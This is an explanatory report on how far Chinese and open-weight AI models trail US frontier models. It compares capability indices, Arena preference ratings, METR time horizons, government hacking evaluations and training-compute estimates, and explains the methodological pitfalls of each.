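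*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics quoted in the story feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. The halt was not complete, since *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) refers to an assessment that the center published on September 17, though it covered only hacking. The GLM-5.2 assessment is the latest in NIST's list of the center's publications to estimate a Chinese model's general capability.

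### Whether one number can describe a model's ability

Both scales assume that a single number can describe how capable a model is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Some evidence suggests that the ECI does capture such an ability. Epoch fits the index without using release dates or training compute, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the resulting scores rose in a straight line over time. When Epoch launched the index, five points also corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. If that still holds, the eight-point gap of early 2026 means the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

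But a single number can hide differences in what models are good at. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialized model can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, posted on LessWrong, replaces the single capability score with four separate skills. The post cites an earlier Epoch analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, whose title names a second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models. The post also tries to place people on the same scale, which is even harder because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and difficult for AI.

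IRT also cannot separate ability from preparation, so if a developer trains toward a benchmark, the higher score counts as higher capability. Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the related problem of developers selectively reporting good results. But it acknowledges that the index can still overestimate models whose developers have optimized for the tests.

Specialization affects the measured lag when the leader and the follower are good at different things. If a follower trailed by six months in every skill, any mix of tests would give a lag of six months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition but far behind it in hacking, so its lag depends on how much weight each domain gets. Even the tie in mathematics is hard to interpret, because all three models in the table scored at least 92 percent on every mathematics test,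 leaving little room for a better model to score higher. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between V4's 97 percent and GPT-5.5's 100 percent is about one problem.

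## Percentage gaps and human preference ratings

The 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The index took the figure from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. The gap seems hard to reconcile with the eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but whether the two figures conflict depends partly on what a percentage of an Arena rating means.

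### How votes become ratings

An Arena visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. About 77 percent of the conversations were in English and 5 percent in Chinese.

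Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which closely resembles the item response theory behind CAISI's scale. The opponent's strength takes the place of the task's difficulty:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's rating minus B's

As in IRT, two models that have never been matched directly can be compared through shared opponents. The constants 10 and 400, which the blogger realcwl explains, follow the Elo ratings used in chess. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, but here the odds are those of winning a vote.

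In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Claude's answer 55.6 percent of the time, leaving ties aside.

The 2.7 percent is the 39-point gap divided by the lower rating, 1,464. This percentage means little by itself because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as on the ECI. Arena adds 1,000 to bring the ratings into the range familiar from chess, and calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic." Without the 1,000, the models would be rated 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4 percent, but the American model would still win five votes out of nine.

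### Stanford's figures from 2023 to 2026

The gap was much larger when the ratings began. In May 2023, GPT-4 was rated above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). With a 300-point lead, GPT-4 would have won about 85 percent of votes between the two. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the American lead at 9.26 percent in January 2024 and 1.70 percent in February 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) added the 2.7 percent figure for March 2026 but gave a different figure for February 2025.

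| Edition | Month | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in percent | US share of votes, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | February 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| 2026 | February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| 2026 | March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The 2026 edition uses ratings that Arena has corrected for the length and formatting of answers. The 2025 edition doesn't mention such a correction, which may explain the difference. Either way, the figures from the two editions don't form one series. Within the 2026 edition, the American lead grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 thirteen months later, although Stanford HAI concluded that the gap "has effectively closed." The gap was unusually small in February 2025, just after DeepSeek had released R1, and it rose and fell over the thirteen months.

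The gap between closed and open-weight models followed a similar course, falling from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024 and then rising to 49 by March 2026. That is ten points more than the gap between the United States and China, because ByteDance's model was closed and scored above the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.

News reports have mixed these ratings with other kinds of scores. The Next Web (2026) contrasted the 2.7 percent with a gap of "between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points" in May 2023. Those two numbers match the gaps Stanford HAI reported for the end of 2023 on MMLU and HumanEval, a coding test. Both are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so they can't show how far the Arena gap has fallen.

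### Bloomberg Intelligence's figures

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes a separate percentage gap based on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported in July 2026 that Chinese models trailed US models by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months.

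In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of "around 3 percent" and also named Bloomberg Intelligence as its source. The scores behind that figure appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 percent of the higher score.

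This percentage depends on whether one counts successes or failures. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 percent larger. Comparing only each side's best model also leaves out the models ranked between and below them. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

Bloomberg's 3 percent is a difference between test scores, while Stanford's 2.7 percent is a difference between ratings with an arbitrary zero. The figures are similar by coincidence, and neither measures a lag in time.

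### How 2.7 percent and eight months can both be true

Stanford's figures can be used to roughly convert Arena points into months. From February 2025 to March 2026, the top American rating rose by 98 points, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead is just over five months of progress. The top Chinese rating rose more slowly, by about 5 points a month, and at that pace it would take about eight months to reach the March 2026 American rating of 1,503. These estimates rely on only two dates, the first of which favored China, but they show that a 2.7 percent gap is compatible with a lag of several months.

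At the American pace, an eight-month lag would be about 60 points, or 4 percent. Some of the remaining difference between Stanford and CAISI comes from the models they compared. Stanford's figure is for ByteDance's model in March, whereas CAISI tested DeepSeek's in the spring, after GPT-5.5 had come out. DeepSeek's best rating in March was 1,424, or 79 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, which would be over ten months at the American pace.

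Large improvements in a model produce small differences on Arena because most requests don't need the improvement. After thirteen months of progress, the newer American model scores 98 points higher than the older one, which means it would win only 64 percent of votes between the two.

Suppose people send 100 requests to a leader and a follower. Both models handle 90 equally well, and the votes on those split 45 to 45. The other ten are hard, and only the leader gets them right, so it wins all ten votes. The total is 55 to 45, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points, or about 2.4 percent at the ratings of March 2026. On a benchmark of only the ten hard requests, the leader would score 100 percent and the follower zero. If the follower needs eight months to learn to solve them, it is eight months behind on hard tasks despite trailing by only 2.4 percent on Arena.

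On tests with right and wrong answers, the gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the maximum. The ECI formula gives the size of this effect. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, two models eight months apart differ by about 9.3 points. On a benchmark with the same slope as WeirdML, 0.08, and a difficulty midway between the two models, the leader scores 59 percent and the follower 41, which is 31 percent lower. On a benchmark about 41 points easier, the same eight-month lag produces scores of 97.5 and 94.9 percent, and the follower's score is 2.7 percent lower.

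A shrinking percentage gap on an aging test can mean that the follower is catching up, that the test has become too easy, or both. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo appeared to be 1 percent apart on MMLU, but Stanford HAI reports a 9 percent gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers per question. At the end of 2024, the best American and Chinese models were 0.3 percentage points apart on MMLU and 8.1 points apart on MMMU, which tests expert-level questions that include images.

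### Formatting, private tests and missing opponents

Voters can prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control. For each vote, it records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It then estimates how much each of these differences affects the votes, alongside the strength of each model. The corrected rating estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting. Style control can't correct for qualities it doesn't count, such as a friendly tone, or for voters who fail to notice a confident mistake.

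Developers can also raise their ratings by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, a difference almost as large as the American lead in March 2026. Each of these ratings had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so the version with the higher rating would often have been ahead by luck.

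The paper also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but it inconsistently reports about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Many of its authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. Still, Arena confirms in its FAQ (2026) that it lets developers test unreleased versions under code names, and that the public leaderboard shows only models that meet both the developer's release criteria and Arena's rules. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI labs.

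Singh and colleagues name four American companies, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, as the main beneficiaries of private testing. If Chinese developers tested fewer versions, the practice made the American lead look larger than it was. Closed developers also benefited from the data they could collect from users. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks.

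Lags are also hard to estimate because they require comparing a follower's new model with a leader's older one. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters. If the older model is no longer shown, voters can't compare the two directly, and the estimate depends on other models that were compared with both. The requests people send may also have changed in the meantime. The current gap in points between two active models is therefore more reliable than any date on which one supposedly matched the other.

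### Closeness in ordinary use

Despite these problems, Arena measures which answers people prefer when they ask their own questions, which fixed tests largely miss. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgments, so the votes reflect more than taste in formatting. With a split of 56 to 44, someone who switches from the best American model to the best Chinese one would often see little difference in everyday answers.

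For companies selling AI models, this closeness can matter more than a lag on the hardest tasks. Stanford HAI expects cost, reliability and performance in particular fields to count for more as the top models become harder to tell apart. China Daily reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to October 7, 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. This suggests that many developers found it good enough for their work, even with five models ahead of it on LiveBench. Price also affects their choice, so heavy use doesn't show that they considered it the best model.

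## Lags on particular abilities

Two models that seem equally good in everyday use can differ greatly on work that takes a person many hours or needs a specialist. Several organizations test for such abilities directly, and the lags they find for the same follower range from about one month to more than seven months.

### Time horizons

To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers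 to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster.

The longest horizon has grown exponentially, so a ratio between two horizons can be turned into months. If the longest horizon doubles every T months, then

lag = T × log2(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two models. A follower with a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings behind, which is a lag of eight months at the four-month doubling time scaling01 gives for software engineering. The formula holds only if both models came out at the same time. If the leader's model came out earlier, the lag also includes the time between the two releases.

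The calculated lag depends heavily on T. With METR's earlier estimate of seven months, the eight-month lag would become fourteen months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The pace also differs between fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found a doubling time of roughly eight months up to mid-2025, as an upper bound. At that pace, a developer with a quarter of the leader's horizon would be sixteen months behind.

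In June 2025, METR published time horizons for six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The longest was 31 minutes, for DeepSeek's updated R1, released that May. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks earlier, had a horizon of 92 minutes, which is almost three times as long, or 1.6 doublings. Including the six weeks between releases, R1 was 7.6 months behind if horizons double every four months, or about a year behind if they double every seven.

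Comparing release dates directly in METR's data gives a lag of about six or seven months, which fits the shorter doubling time better. The first model with a longer horizon than the updated R1 was o1, at 39 minutes, which came out 5.7 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 had a slightly shorter horizon than the updated R1, at 29 minutes, and came out 7.2 months before it.

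R1 was further behind at a higher standard of reliability. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the updated R1, this was under four minutes, a length that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 8.5 months earlier. The original R1 did slightly better than the update on this measure.

These figures are rough. The margin of error puts the updated R1's 50 percent horizon between 13 and 64 minutes, a range of more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller, because all the models attempted similar tasks and some of the error is common to them all. METR also spent only about one workday per model on getting good performance out of it, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so the Chinese models may have been capable of more.

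The latest Chinese model for which METR lists a result is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its horizon was just under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eight to nine months earlier. The formula gives a similar lag of about eight months. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is about 1.3 doublings longer and adds about five months at a four-month doubling time.

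METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks. According to *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a LessWrong post, the new set had no results for Chinese models, and METR's list of updates up to May 2026 shows none. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the leader's true horizon were 32 hours but was measured at 16, the calculated lag would be four months too short.

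The same LessWrong post argues that a Chinese model can match a leading Western one on METR's tasks by trying twice, and still cost less. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest they are not. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only on tasks with mixed results, and only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

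### Hacking

Governments have tested hacking more often than any other single ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with more than ten years in the field. Only eight tasks are at the top level. Each model gets five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

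AISI also has models attack simulated computer networks. The main one, a company network called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out. V4's lag on the network was therefore longer than seven months, outside AISI's headline range.

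AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so progress through them is weak evidence of how models would perform against well-protected systems. AISI made no special effort to tune its setup to the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

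Each model could process the same maximum amount of text, regardless of price. A full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4 about 70 times. Repeated runs would shorten the effective lag if V4 fails by chance, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, a public test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2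 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and it can't be calculated from the step counts because the steps aren't equally hard. They ran only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' external safeguards, so they compared the model with abilities that ordinary customers of the American models could not fully use.

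AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought an unusually large jump in hacking ability that April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close within four months. Launched in mid-August, it scores 160 on a version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 at 157, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also likened GLM-5.3's hacking ability to that of Mythos Preview.

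Epoch AI's headline figure, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is longer than AISI's, but Epoch counted back from October 2026, two months after GLM-5.3 launched. Counting from the launch, as AISI does, gives a lag of roughly four to five months. The longer figure better describes October, when no open-weight model had yet passed GLM-5.3 and the best closed models had reached 171.

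The next strong open-weight model had a similar lag. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, so the jump of April 2026 had not left open-weight developers further behind.

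### Furniture and research mathematics

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by about seven months on its furniture test, which is summarized in its *Open-weight models*. The test uses 60 photos from three IKEA builds to measure how well a model reasons about what it sees and how parts fit together in space. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in the ten months to September 2026. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag amounted to about 36 percentage points, so an open-weight model could be far less useful for this work even though the lag is of ordinary length.

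On FrontierMath, the lag is more than seven months. In Epoch's early results, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. Aigazine, a minor news site, had earlier reported from Epoch's data that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on the test's three easier tiers and further behind on harder problems. Both comparisons include OpenAI models, which may have benefited from OpenAI's access to most of the problems.

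The lag in mathematics nearly disappears on easier tests, though these barely distinguish the best models. GLM-5.2 scored 99.2 percent on the AIME, a competition for school students, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures relayed by the newsletter Latent Space.

### Testing the pattern

These results suggest that followers are closest on coding and short tasks, and further behind on long autonomous tasks, hard mathematics and hacking. The cleanest check is to compare a single follower model's lags on different abilities, because the developer and release date stay the same.

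| Follower | Test | Closed model for comparison | Age of closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Pro (coding) | ahead of GPT-5.5 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (network) | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | WebDev Arena (web pages) | ahead of Claude Fable 5 | 1 month |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (general) | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4–5 months |
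| Kimi K3 | FrontierMath | behind GPT-5.2 Pro | 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (general) | level with Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new networks | level with Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

All three models did best on coding or on the Artificial Analysis scale. But the lags in hacking look less unusual when compared with other general measures. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general capability, which is within AISI's range for hacking. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI is also close to the lags of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in hacking. Followers may be unusually close on coding rather than unusually far behind on hacking.

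Small differences in reliability add up over long tasks, which widens the gap between the leader's and follower's scores but doesn't lengthen the follower's lag in months. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task 37 percent of the time, while a model at 98 percent per step completes it only 13 percent of the time. If the leader was at 98 percent five months ago, it also completed 13 percent of hundred-step tasks then, so a follower now at 98 percent is five months behind at any task length. A longer lag on long tasks must have another cause, such as the follower having had less training in planning.

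Some results go against the pattern. The lag is seven months on Epoch's furniture questions, even though they aren't long projects. On a long-horizon coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 against GPT-5.5's 72.6, according to Latent Space. Towards AI's *TAI #210* describes a stronger counterexample, an Artificial Analysis test called AA-Briefcase. It has 91 tasks from office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails and files to search. GLM-5.2 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 but ahead of GPT-5.5.

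AA-Briefcase is private as well as long, so the longer lags on private benchmarks can't explain everything either. ExploitBench supports the same conclusion, because it is public and Kimi K3 still did badly on it.

The best explanation is that followers choose which abilities to train. scaling01 sorted the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 and counted 12 for vision, 12 for agent tasks and eight for coding. None tested hacking, and the only mathematics was fairly easy. A developer may train for things it doesn't report, but the list closely matches Kimi K3's strengths. Coding also suits a follower because a program can check the answers, which makes it easy to train on, and because customers pay for it. But the same reasons apply to the leaders, so they can't by themselves explain why followers get closer in coding.

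A follower can improve quickly when it turns to an ability it had neglected, as Z.ai did with cyber skills. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score from two months before, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws in software, it scored 84.5 percent, just above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent. Those are Z.ai's own results, but 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

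GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

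The Decoder suggests another reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as a US official alleges, the model would have learned little about hacking from them, because Anthropic's filters block hacking requests. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement suggests that a lack of such answers doesn't hold a follower back for long once it makes the ability a priority. Defenders who plan around a lag of several months in hacking are therefore partly relying on Chinese developers not to prioritize it.

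## Gaps in training compute and effective compute

The measures described so far are all based on what models can do. Analysts can instead compare the resources developers put into them, especially training compute. Developers cannot distort that comparison by training toward a test. But companies with closed models rarely disclose their training compute, and models trained with similar amounts can differ widely in ability.

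### How analysts estimate training compute

If a developer reveals the size of its model and the amount of training text, an analyst can count the arithmetic. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training on one token takes about six operations per parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. With 36 trillion training tokens, its total is about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

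The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, often around 40 percent. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth more than the first method gives.

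For closed models, analysts have to guess most of these inputs. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" for DeepSeek R1, "likely" for GPT-4 and "speculative" for GPT-5, and it gives none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.

Small changes in the guesses can change the result severalfold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of closed models from public information, had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov lowered his guesses to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The formula then gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier estimate.

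Estimates also differ in which stages of training they include. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in post-training it learns to answer questions, reason and use tools. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining once used 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Post-training now matters much more, but many estimates leave parts of it out. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for the April and July 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B, although the July version scores six points higher on the ECI.

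### From a ratio to months

To turn a compute gap into a lag, an analyst needs to know how fast the leaders' training compute is growing:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the lag is ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.43 years, or 17 months. As with time horizons, this assumes both models came out at the same time.

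Fivefold growth is at the top of the range of four to five that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. On Epoch AI's estimates, the largest training runs grew from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That is almost fourfold a year, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At that rate, a tenfold deficit in compute corresponds to a lag of 20 months.

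The compute behind the best models has grown much more slowly. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, but Epoch AI estimates that it used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. That is growth of 1.6-fold a year, at which a tenfold deficit would be worth almost five years. GPT-5 even used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

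An analyst can avoid using a growth rate by measuring how long one developer took to match another's training compute. Epoch AI measured lags in both compute and benchmark scores in a November 2024 study of open models. The best open models had matched the benchmark scores of closed ones 5 to 22 months later, depending on the benchmark. The largest open training runs had matched the compute of the largest closed ones about 15 months later. The two measures gave similar results at the time, and Epoch summarized the lag as about a year.

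Gaps in training compute no longer match gaps in capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with less raw compute than GPT-4, which came out 37 months earlier, yet CAISI put it only about eight months behind the frontier.

### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress, usually called algorithmic progress, as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Effective compute accounts for this progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the training methods relative to a base year. If methods have become six times as efficient since the base year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

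Analysts estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same capability. This requires a common scale such as the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 with about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Nine months later, DeepSeek's updated V3 scored 136.5 with an eighth as much compute. An estimate from a single pair depends heavily on the models chosen, and the compute figure for Claude is speculative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used many models and put the gain at about sixfold a year, higher than earlier estimates, including a widely used one from 2024 of about threefold.

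When a leader and a follower share their methods, the ratio between them is the same in effective compute as in training compute, but the lag is shorter because effective compute grows faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. A tenfold deficit then corresponds to a lag of ln(10) / ln(30) years, or about eight months.

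| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag from a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | none | 17 months |
| 5× | 3× | 10 months |
| 5× | 6× | 8 months |
| 5× | 60× | 5 months |
| 1.6× | 6× | 12 months |

The sixtyfold gain comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post about how little compute later models need to match earlier ones. A commenter objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Both are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could match them with far less. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched Grok 3 within six months on about a seventieth of the compute. The commenter accepts that such reductions are real but wants to keep them separate from progress in the most efficient methods. Sixfold is the better choice for the lag formula, which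 depends on the pace of the frontier, not on the reductions available to someone copying an inefficient model.

The eight-month figure also depends on methods spreading immediately. If the follower adopts each improvement six months late, its methods are less efficient by a factor of 6^0.5, or 2.4. The tenfold deficit in training compute becomes a 24-fold deficit in effective compute, and the lag grows to eleven months.

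Even methods that spread immediately may help the leader more than the follower. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations save more compute in larger training runs. If a new method doubles the follower's efficiency but triples the leader's, a tenfold gap in effective compute becomes fifteenfold, and the lag rises from eight months to almost ten. Compute can also speed up the search for better methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, investment in compute therefore also produces algorithmic progress.

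### Anthropic's statement on training compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer made a rare disclosure about training compute that let outsiders check their estimates. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates for these models had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability gains in recent years. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the 10^26 FLOP figure includes post-training.

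Kaplan supported the argument with data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, although they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Comparing pretraining alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

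If analysts overestimate a leader's compute, they also overestimate the follower's lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 10^25 FLOP. Nesov's old estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series was thirty times that amount, which implies a lag of twelve months if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. The new estimate is seven times DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute, which implies a lag of seven months at the same growth rate.

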